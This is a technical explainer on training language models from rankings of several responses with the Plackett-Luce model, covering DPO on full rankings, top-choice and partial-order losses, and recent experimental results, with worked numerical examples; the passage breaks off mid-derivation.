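# Preference optimisation from rankings of several responses under Plackett-Luce models

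## From choosing between two responses to ranking several

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that uses judgements about which outputs are better. Usually a rater, either a person or another AI system, picks the better of two outputs. In some methods, the rater instead ranks three or more outputs from best to worst. To learn from these rankings, a developer needs a statistical model of how they arise. The standard choice is the Plackett-Luce model, which psychologists and statisticians developed decades before anyone used it to train a language model. For two outputs, it reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which is the usual assumption when training on pairs.

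A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt $x$, and returns another, the response $y$. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response and samples one according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. These probabilities are the policy. Preference training changes the policy of a model that can already write passably. The model before this training is the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and developers want the trained policy to improve on it without moving too far from it.

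Improvement here means a higher reward, $r(x,y)$, a real number for each response to a prompt. Nobody observes this number, so the developer has to infer it from the raters' judgements. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat it as a hidden quantity behind those judgements.

Comparing two responses doesn't require raters to share a scale, because the same rater judges both at the same time. Scoring each response out of ten would, since one person's 7 is another's 5, and the same person may mark more harshly at the end of a long day. Relative judgements are also often easier to collect than answers written by experts, as Rafailov and colleagues note. However, a single verdict of "A over B" doesn't show how much better A is. That has to be inferred from how often raters prefer A. If nine raters in ten pick A over B, A is probably a good deal better;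 if eleven in twenty do, the two are close.

### Two responses: Bradley-Terry

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry turned this idea into a formula in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied the same model in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a special case of it. Give each response a positive strength $s = \exp(r)$. Then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

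where $A \succ B$ means that the rater places A above B.

If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have strengths 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A beats B with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3) = 0.625. The strengths sum to 1 here only for convenience. In terms of rewards, $r_A = \log 0.5 = -0.69$ and $r_B = \log 0.3 = -1.20$, and applying the logistic function to the gap of 0.51 gives the same 0.625. This probability would result if five people in eight firmly preferred A and the other three firmly preferred B, or if every person wavered and chose A five times out of eight. Pairwise counts cannot distinguish these cases when each rater judges only once.

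### Several responses: Luce and Plackett

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices from a set of any size. Under his choice axiom the odds between two items stay the same whatever else is on offer. Luce proved that choice probabilities obey the axiom exactly when strengths exist such that

$$P(i \text{ from } S) = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in S} s_j}$$

for every set $S$ and every item $i$ in it. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, restates the result with one proviso, that no choice probability is exactly 0 or 1.

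The axiom covers the choice of a single item, and a ranking takes one more assumption. Goodman and Nguyen, who derive the axiom from a different premise, name it as Luce's Ranking Postulate: the rater fills the places from the top, picking a winner from the whole list, then a runner-up from what remains, and so on down. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, came to the problem as a statistician looking for probability distributions over all the orderings of a set of objects, and applied his results to election voting. He derived the same formula, which is how the model got its double name, according to Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2018), in *Modelling rankings in R*. For a candidate list, meaning the $K$ responses to one prompt that a rater sees and ranks, it reads

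$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{s_{y_k}}{s_{y_k} + s_{y_{k+1}} + \dots + s_{y_K}}$$

Each factor applies Luce's rule to the responses not yet ranked. The last factor is always 1, because only one response is left. With $K = 2$, the product is therefore $s_{y_1}/(s_{y_1}+s_{y_2})$, which is the Bradley-Terry probability.

For A, B and C the six possible rankings come out as follows.

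| Ranking | First place × second place | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.5 × 0.3/0.5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 0.5 × 0.2/0.5 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 0.3 × 0.5/0.7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 0.3 × 0.2/0.7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 × 0.5/0.8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 × 0.3/0.8 | 0.075 |

A response's first-place share is the proportion of rankings in which it comes first. Adding the two rows in which each response comes first gives 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, so when the strengths sum to 1, they equal the first-place shares. A ranks above B in the first, second and fifth rows, which add up to 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.125 = 0.625, the same probability that Bradley-Terry gives.

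The model's simplicity comes from a strong restriction on the distributions it can represent. A general distribution over the six orderings of three items has five free parameters, while a Plackett-Luce distribution has two. With nine items, the numbers are 362,879 and eight.

The top-down order also matters. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, call it repeated selection and compare it with repeated elimination, in which the rater removes the worst item first and works upwards. If a rater eliminates items with probability proportional to 1/strength, A comes first on the list of three 53.3 per cent of the time, instead of 50 per cent under repeated selection. On any list of two, this rater behaves exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, so pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal the difference.

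### What the other responses on the list can change

Luce's axiom is also called independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the example, the odds between A and B for first place are 0.5 to 0.3, or 5 to 3. Removing C from the list changes their probabilities to 0.625 and 0.375, but the odds are still 5 to 3. If C is ranked first, the odds between A and B for second place are also 5 to 3.

This is probably the least believable part of the model. Suppose we add a fourth response, A′, which is A with a few words changed. Raters who liked A will presumably split between A and A′, so B should keep its 30 per cent share of first places. Under Plackett-Luce, however, A′ also has a strength of 0.5, so the total rises to 1.5 and B's share drops to 20 per cent. A language model sampled several times on one prompt can easily return such near-copies. The problem arises only when some options are duplicated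 more than others. In Yellott's example, a person who may take one drink should choose coffee just as often from one coffee, one tea and one milk as from $k$ identical cups of each. Plackett-Luce gives this result, because the total strength of each kind of drink grows by the same factor and the shares don't change.

Ragain and Ugander tested how badly the axiom fails on real rankings by comparing Plackett-Luce with more flexible models that drop it. They used sushi preferences, ranked-choice elections, NASCAR races and search results. Across the collection, the flexible models gave unseen rankings a higher probability than Plackett-Luce did. Plackett-Luce did about as well for the top place but worse for the places below, so the axiom's failure matters more when fitting the whole ranking than when predicting only first place.

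When the axiom does hold, Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017) point out in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, the order of any subset of the items also follows Plackett-Luce with the same strengths, provided the choice of subset does not depend on the result. They give an example with strengths of 14, 5 and 1 in which only the top two places of each ranking are recorded. The strongest item should beat the weakest 93.3 per cent of the time, but it wins only 76 per cent of the time in rankings that record both, because the weakest item is recorded only when it has done unusually well.

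### What rankings leave open about the rewards

Adding the same number $c$ to every reward multiplies every strength by $\exp(c)$, which cancels in each fraction. Strengths of 5, 3 and 2 therefore produce the same table as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Rafailov and colleagues note that the constant can also differ between prompts. Rankings can therefore determine only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. Three bad responses and three excellent ones can produce identical tables, and no number of rankings within each list would reveal which list is better.

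Multiplying the rewards is another matter. Doubling them squares the strengths, and A's chance against B rises from 0.625 to 0.735.

### The same model as a race

The Plackett-Luce model can also be described without a sequence of choices. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled a person as comparing objects whose felt values vary at random and picking whichever feels best at that moment. Let the value of each response be its reward plus independent noise from the Gumbel (or double exponential) distribution, for which the probability of a draw below $t$ is $\exp(-e^{-t})$. Sorting the responses by these noisy values, highest first, gives exactly the Plackett-Luce probabilities. Yellott, who credits the result for single choices to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley, proves it with what amounts to a race. Each response has an alarm clock that rings after a random exponential waiting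 time, at a rate equal to the response's strength, so A's clock takes 2 minutes on average, B's 3.3 and C's 5. A rings first with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2). Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so once A has rung, B rings before C with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), which is the second factor in the formula. Minus the logarithm of a ringing time is the reward plus Gumbel noise, so the clocks ring in the same order as the sorted values.

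Yellott asked whether noise distributions other than the Gumbel also give the same predictions as Luce's axiom. Some do when people choose only between pairs, but only the Gumbel does once people also choose from sets of three. Adding a third response therefore makes it possible to test the assumption of Gumbel noise, which cannot be tested with pairs alone.

In *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, Nagpal (2025) looks at the assumption from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. Plackett-Luce has the same form as the Cox proportional-hazards model, in which the ratio between two clocks' rates stays constant for the whole race. Nagpal expects this proportionality to fail on polarising subjects, where groups of people differ, and the model to misjudge preferences as a result. Nagpal argues this from the form of the model and offers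 no data, but the worry is reasonable.

Groups with different preferences can also produce a majority cycle, or Condorcet cycle, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. This can happen even when each person's ranking is consistent. No set of strengths can reproduce such a cycle, because under both Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce the majority always prefers the stronger response.

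### From rewards to a policy: entropy and KL divergence

Once a developer has rewards, the policy still has to divide its probability among the responses. Always giving the best one is a possible answer, but it throws away all variety. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)$$

With natural logarithms, a policy that gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030. An even split has an entropy of $\log 3 = 1.099$, the maximum for three responses, and a policy that always gives A has an entropy of zero.

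Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. It equals zero only when the two distributions match, and swapping them generally changes its value. If the reference model gives each of three responses, A, B and C, with probability 1/3, a policy that gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a divergence of 0.203 − 0.032 − 0.102 = 0.069, and a policy that always gives A has a divergence of 1.099.

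In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward to the raters' judgements and then look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this penalty. A fitted reward is trustworthy only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. A developer who cares mainly about variety can instead add $\alpha H(\pi)$ to the expected reward, where a larger entropy coefficient $\alpha$ favours a more varied policy. When the reference model is uniform over the $K$ candidates, the KL divergence is $\log K - H(\pi)$, so the two approaches coincide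 when $\alpha = \beta$.

The size of the coefficient $\beta$ can change which of two policies scores higher. With $\beta = 1$ and the uniform reference, always giving A scores −0.69 − 1.10 = −1.79, while the 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 policy scores higher, at −1.03 − 0.07 = −1.10. With $\beta = 0.1$, always giving A scores higher, at −0.80 compared with −1.04.

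## Direct preference optimisation trained on whole rankings

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on raters' judgements, without the separate reward model and reinforcement learning used in RLHF. Developers mostly use DPO on pairs of responses, but an appendix to their paper extends it to rankings of any length.

### The best policy for a given reward

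DPO starts from the objective at the end of the previous section, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. For a single prompt, writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}$$

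The denominator on the right is the reference model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$. These products don't generally sum to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, produces a proper policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

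$Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the single best policy. Rafailov and colleagues credit this formula to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

With a uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives responses A, B and C with probabilities of exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the score of −1.10 in the previous section was the highest possible. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises each strength to the tenth power, and the best policy gives A 99.4 per cent of the time. $\beta$ and the reference model therefore determine whether the best policy reproduces the first-place shares, as the next section explains.

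The reference model matters as much as the reward. Suppose the reference model assigns probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to responses A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$.

| Response | Reference | Strength | Product | Best policy | Best policy ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.345 | 1.724 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.310 | 1.034 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.345 | 0.690 |

The products add up to $Z = 0.29$. A is 2.5 times as strong as C, but the reference model produces C 2.5 times as often as A, so the best policy produces them equally often.

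### From the policy back to the ranking

Taking logarithms and rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}}_{h(x,y)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term, $h$, is the implicit reward. It is easy to compute, because a language model's log-probability for a whole response is the sum of its log-probabilities for the tokens (words or pieces of words) in it. $Z(x)$ is hard to compute, because it is a sum over every text the model could write.

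Fortunately, the probability of a ranking doesn't depend on $Z(x)$. The formula above makes each response's strength $\exp(r) = Z(x)^\beta \exp(h)$. With the responses numbered from best to worst, stage $k$ of the Plackett-Luce formula becomes

$$\frac{\exp(r(x,y_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(r(x,y_j))} = \frac{Z(x)^\beta \exp(h(x,y_k))}{Z(x)^\beta \sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(h(x,y_j))} = \frac{\exp(h(x,y_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(h(x,y_j))}$$

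The sum in the denominator gets shorter at each stage, but every remaining term contains the same factor because all $K$ responses answer the same prompt.

The last column of the table confirms this. With $\beta = 1$, it holds the values of $\exp(h)$, which add up to 3.448. A therefore comes first with probability 1.724/3.448 = 0.5, and B then beats C with probability 1.034/(1.034 + 0.690) = 0.6. The ranking A, B, C has probability 0.3, the same as when calculated from the strengths.

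Using the implicit reward doesn't limit which preferences the model can express. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a positive probability, each set of reward differences corresponds to exactly one policy.

### The full-ranking loss and the top-choice loss

In training, the developer replaces the unknown best policy $\pi^*$ with the current policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and adjusts $\theta$ to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. Let $h_\theta$ be the implicit reward with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. For one ranked list, the full-ranking loss is

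$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(h_\theta(x,y_k))}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}\exp(h_\theta(x,y_j))}$$

Keeping only the first term of the sum gives the top-choice loss, which uses the winner and ignores the order of the rest:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top}} = -\log \frac{\exp(h_\theta(x,y_1))}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(h_\theta(x,y_j))}$$

With two responses, both are the ordinary DPO loss.

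The top-choice loss suits data in which only the winner is known. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, derived it for language models that recommend products or films, and named it S-DPO. The winner is an item the user chose, and the losers are a sample of items the user has not interacted with. The losers are unranked, so a full-ranking loss would require a made-up order. *On Negative-aware Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) writes the S-DPO loss as $-\log \sigma(\log(a/b))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $a$ is $\exp(h)$ for the winner and $b$ is the sum of $\exp(h)$ over the losers. This equals the top-choice loss because $\sigma(\log(a/b)) = a/(a+b)$.

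Economists call the underlying model the multinomial logit. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) derives the loss from this model, using the Gumbel noise described in the previous section, and adds a version for raters who rank only their top $k$ responses. The full-ranking loss and S-DPO appear below as baselines for Soft Preference Optimization.

*STAIF* (Hong, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the top-choice loss to teach a model to follow instructions with many requirements. To produce the losing responses, an AI system removes or reverses a subjective requirement, such as an encouraging tone, and then answers the altered instruction. The resulting loss is mathematically the same as InfoNCE, a contrastive learning loss that trains a model to pick out the one true match in a set. Hong and colleagues cite this as a reason to use many losers per winner, since a larger set tightens a bound on mutual information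 that InfoNCE optimises. This gives some support for longer lists, though a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a better policy.

### What each loss pushes up and down

For one list, a step of gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta \sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x)$$

so each response has a single coefficient, $a_k$. A positive coefficient pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down.

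*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which is a sum over stages. At each stage, the response the rater picked gets $1 - p$ and every other remaining response gets $-p$, where $p$ is that response's probability of being picked next under the current implicit rewards. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and all remaining responses have the same $p$. With four responses, $p$ is 1/4 at the first stage, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third.

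| | Ranked 1st | Ranked 2nd | Ranked 3rd | Ranked 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 (the top-choice loss) | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Stage 2 | | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Stage 3 | | | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| Sum of the stages (the full-ranking loss) | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |
| DPO summed over all six pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |

The top-choice loss pushes the winner up and the other three responses down equally, even though the runner-up may be nearly as good as the winner. The full-ranking loss also pushes the runner-up up and leaves the third response almost unchanged. Its largest coefficient in magnitude is on the last response, which loses at all three stages. This imbalance grows with the length of the list. With ten responses, the loss pushes the top six up, and the coefficients range from +0.90 for the first response to −1.93 for the last.

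The bottom row of the table comes from treating the ranking as six separate pairs, each of which contributes +0.5 to its winner and −0.5 to its loser. Halving these totals to match the full-ranking loss at the top gives +0.75, +0.25, −0.25 and −0.75, so the all-pairs loss raises the second response's score less and lowers the last response's score less. It also treats the pairs as independent. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of one correct response and two incorrect ones, all with equal scores. The correct one comes first with probability 1/3, but multiplying the probabilities of its two pairwise wins gives 1/4. A later section covers the bias that splitting rankings into pairs can cause.

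The coefficients change as the policy learns. Under the top-choice loss, the winner's coefficient shrinks as its chance of coming first grows, and the loser with the highest implicit reward gets the largest negative coefficient. Under the full-ranking loss, once the implicit rewards match strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a ranking of A, B, C gives coefficients of +0.5, +0.1 and −0.6. Different rankings from other raters offset these coefficients. Each response's coefficients average to zero, and the policy stabilises, if the six possible rankings occur as often as Plackett-Luce predicts. If a list has only one ranking, there is no such offset, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the implicit rewards widen.

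In every row for a complete loss, the coefficients add up to zero because the loss depends only on differences between implicit rewards. The loss can therefore fall while the winner becomes less probable, provided the losers become less probable faster. The probabilities of all the responses depend on the same model parameters, so even a response with a coefficient of zero can change in probability.

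Using the whole ranking has two drawbacks. First, each update needs the current policy's probabilities for all $K$ responses instead of two, so memory use and computing time grow accordingly. Second, mistakes low in the ranking affect the loss. A rater who has carefully chosen the best of four responses may not order the two worst as carefully. At the start of training, swapping those two changes each of their coefficients by 1.00, while swapping the top two changes theirs by only 0.33. Under the top-choice loss, swapping the bottom two has no effect, while swapping the top two changes each of their coefficients by 1.00. A developer who trusts only the raters' first choices therefore has good reason to prefer the top-choice loss.

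### RRHF, PRO and LiPO

Three earlier methods also train on ranked lists. They differ in how they score a response and in how they weight the comparisons.

In *RRHF*, Yuan and colleagues (2023) score each response by its log-probability under the model being trained. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that a ranking loss then aligns these scores with the raters' order. The responses can come from the model itself, other models or human experts. Yuan and colleagues wanted to avoid the heavy computation and sensitive hyperparameters of reinforcement learning.

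*Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presents preference ranking optimisation, or PRO, which also uses the policy itself as the reward model. PRO compares the best response with all the others, then the second-best with those below it, and so on down the list. Song and colleagues distinguish this from Plackett-Luce, which it resembles. They say that a Plackett-Luce model combines many rankings of the same fixed candidates and estimates one parameter per candidate, whereas PRO learns a general preference from lists that all contain different candidates. This distinction matters less here than for horse races or elections, because a language model computes its score from the text, and Plackett-Luce DPO handles new candidates in the same way as PRO.

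Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrow from research on search engines, where a mistake on the first line of results matters more than one on the tenth. Their main method, LiPO-λ, is the all-pairs DPO loss with a weight on each pair:

$$\Delta_{i,j} = |G_i - G_j| \cdot \left| \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(i))} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau(j))} \right|$$

Here $G$ is a gain based on how good the rater judged each response to be, and $\tau$ is the response's position when ranked by the model's current scores. For the same difference in gain, a pair in positions 1 and 2 gets 5.3 times the weight of a pair in positions 3 and 4. Unlike the full-ranking loss, this weighting reduces the influence of mistakes near the bottom. The weights also change during training as the model's ranking changes.

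The published scores for these methods come from models from 2023 and 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Studies from 2026 give a better idea of when training on a whole ranking helps.

### Caption chains with a known order

The full-ranking loss should do best when the order is beyond doubt. Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) built such a dataset in *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*. They started from a detailed and accurate description of a video and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly add one error, such as a wrong object or action, to the latest caption. Each caption keeps all the errors of the one before it, so the chain has a definite order from best to worst. Ordinary responses often have no clear order. For a picture of an empty table, for example, it is hard to say whether "a bowl of fruit on a table" is a better caption than "a pitcher of water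 on a table".

The researchers made 16,000 training chains from two video collections and used them to train two small models, PerceptionLM-1B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the best caption, with three preference methods. DPO used the top two captions, multi-preference optimisation (MPO) set the top caption against all the others regardless of their order, and the third method used the full-ranking loss. Claude then scored captions for new videos from 1 to 10. On the larger collection of test videos, the scores for relevance (accuracy and freedom from invented details) were as follows:

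| Training method | PerceptionLM-1B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.35 | 7.31 |
| DPO, top two captions | 7.57 | 7.33 |
| MPO, top caption against the rest | 7.57 | 7.35 |
| Full-ranking loss | 7.67 | 7.46 |

The full-ranking loss scored highest or tied for highest on every measure, but its lead over MPO was only about a tenth of a point. Switching PerceptionLM from imitation to any kind of preference training made far more difference. Claude, which judged the captions, had also written the errors that the models learnt to avoid, and this might have favoured methods trained on those errors. As a check, a second AI judge, GPT-OSS-20B, scored the same captions, and its relevance scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with Claude's. In a separate comparison on 100 videos, people preferred PerceptionLM's captions after full-ranking training over its captions after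 MPO 53 per cent of the time.

All three preference methods added a small next-word prediction loss to stop the models' writing from collapsing. As the coefficients showed, a ranking loss alone doesn't guarantee that good responses become more probable. Blume and colleagues also found that the gains from ranking depended on training the part of the model that processes the video as well as the part that writes.

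### Rankings that may be wrong

*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where the prompt and the candidate list are fixed but the recorded order may be wrong. Raters may be inconsistent, two responses may be nearly equal, or a reward model used to produce the ranking may have made a mistake.

Their correction prepares for the worst. It lets an imaginary opponent move a fraction $\rho$ of the probability from the recorded ranking to whatever ranking would hurt the policy most. The resulting loss is

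$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\text{recorded ranking}) + \rho\,\max_{\text{rankings}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the policy's current order, so sorting the scores finds it without a search through all $K!$ orders. With implicit strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for responses A, B and C, the worst ranking is C, B, A, which has a probability of 0.075. If the recorded ranking is A, B, C and $\rho = 0.05$, the loss rises from 1.20 to 0.95 × 1.20 + 0.05 × 2.59 = 1.27.

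The second term grows as the policy's scores spread apart, so the correction discourages overconfidence. With two responses and $\rho = 0.05$, for example, the loss is lowest when the policy implies a 95 per cent chance for the preferred response. Without the correction, a single recorded preference would keep pushing that chance towards 100 per cent.

The researchers tested the method by training models on corrupted rankings from UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt. One type of corruption swapped the neighbouring pair with the closest scores. A more serious type moved a lower-ranked response to first place. The researchers then compared each model's order with clean rankings of new lists using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Qwen3-8B, the larger of the two models in their main results, scored as follows.

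| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Full-ranking loss | Corrected, ρ = 0.05 | Corrected, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest pair swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong winner in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

With clean rankings, the correction slightly lowered the scores. Swapping nearly equal responses lowered every score a little, and the correction made little difference. The correction helped most when every list had the wrong winner, and only with the smaller $\rho$. Even with a score of 0.146, the model ordered only 57 per cent of pairs correctly. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same pattern for wrong winners, but with clean rankings it scored slightly higher with DPO on pairs than with the full-ranking loss (0.298 against 0.288).

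Wu and colleagues attribute the damage from a wrong winner to the weight of the early stages in the Plackett-Luce likelihood. The effect is also visible in the coefficients. Moving the last of four responses to first place changes its initial coefficient from −1.08 to +0.75 and moves each of the other three down one place.

A second experiment tested whether longer lists help when the policy writes its own candidates and a reward model ranks them. For Qwen3-8B, the reward model scored the trained model's response higher than the starting model's on 67.2 per cent of prompts after training on pairs and on 65.6 per cent after training on lists of four. With the correction at $\rho = 0.05$, the figures rose to 69.5 per cent for pairs and 71.9 per cent for lists of four. Longer lists therefore did not improve results without the correction, which also helped pairs. On this measure, the best $\rho$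 for lists of four was 0.02 for the smaller model and 0.05 for the larger one, so developers would have to tune it.

### Rankings with gaps

Sometimes no complete ranking exists. Yamashita and colleagues consider programs that must pass several tests. Program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 3, and program 3 passes only test 1. Program 1 is clearly better than program 3 because it passes every test program 3 passes and one more. Economists call this Pareto dominance. Program 2 is not comparable with either, because it passes test 3, which both of the others fail, but fails test 1, which they both pass.

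Their method, partial-order likelihood policy optimisation (POLPO), adds up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the rankings consistent with the known comparisons and takes the negative logarithm of the total. In the running example, suppose a developer knows only that A is better than C. The possible rankings are A, B, C; A, C, B; and B, A, C, and their probabilities add up to 0.300 + 0.200 + 0.214 = 0.714. This equals 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), the Bradley-Terry probability for A against C, so the loss doesn't depend on B. If the developer knows that A is better than both B and C, the total is 0.5, which gives the top-choice loss. With a complete ranking, only one term remains, which gives the full-ranking loss.

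Adding up the rankings one by one quickly becomes impractical as the number of responses grows. Zhu, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Mult-DPO*, face the same problem in recommendation, where a user may like several items without ranking them. They replace the sum with a simpler loss that is never smaller than the exact one. Yamashita and colleagues compute the sum exactly by working through subsets of responses. Eight responses have 40,320 possible rankings but only 256 subsets. In their coding experiments, this added less than 0.1 per cent to the training time compared with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that also scores a group of responses to each prompt.

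GRPO needs a single numerical reward for each response. The researchers tried two versions, one that rewards only programs that pass every test and one that rewards the share of tests passed. They also ran DPO separately on every pair in which one response dominates the other. The table gives the percentage of new problems on which the final model met every requirement. MBPP and APPS are collections of programming problems, and IFM5 tests instructions with one to five requirements.

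| Method | MBPP, Qwen3-0.6B | MBPP, Qwen3-4B | APPS, introductory | IFM5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.0 | 62.4 | 20.5 | 27.1 |
| GRPO, all tests or nothing | 41.5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, share of tests passed | 42.5 | 66.6 | 23.3 | 57.1 |
| DPO on separate pairs | 39.7 | 66.3 | 21.7 | 61.0 |
| POLPO | 44.7 | 67.9 | 25.9 | 61.3 |

The last two rows use the same comparisons, so they show the effect of treating those comparisons jointly instead of as separate pairs. The joint loss did clearly better on MBPP with the smaller model, where the figures are averages of three training runs. Its lead with the larger model was small, and the APPS result comes from a single run. On IFM5, the two methods performed almost equally and both did better than GRPO, so most of the benefit there seems to come from using Pareto comparisons, whether jointly or as separate pairs.

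A policy trained on a single reward can score well on average and still fail a rare case. In a small test problem, the policy had to complete a program that prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11 and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. The tests covered the numbers from 1 to 60, of which only 33 requires "FizzBuzz". After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy that GRPO had trained on the share of tests passed was passing 98 per cent of tests on average, but it had only a 0.03 per cent chance of getting 33 right. With POLPO, the chance was 99.3 per cent. If two programs differ only in that one gets 33 right, that program dominates the other, so POLPO ranks it higher, although its share of tests passed is barely larger.

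A group of responses in which none dominates another provides no training signal for POLPO. This can happen when each response meets a different part of the requirements. Yamashita and colleagues suggest looking for sampling methods that produce clear improvements more often.

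## Preference-matching RLHF and first-place shares

A ranking loss recovers the differences in reward between responses, but it doesn't determine how often a language model should give each one. If 50 per cent of raters rank response A first, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C, a developer might want the model to give the responses in the same proportions. Whether it does depends on the term the developer adds to the expected reward in the training objective, and even with perfect rewards, the optimal policy may almost never give B or C.

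### Reward plus entropy

Suppose the developer maximises the expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy, with no reference model. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) + \alpha H(\pi) = -\alpha \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)}$$

As with the KL penalty in the previous section, dividing each $\exp(r/\alpha)$ by their total gives the best policy:

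$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\alpha)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(r(x,y')/\alpha)}$$

Under Plackett-Luce, the first-place share $w(y)$ of a response is its strength, $\exp(r)$, divided by the total strength. That total cancels, which leaves

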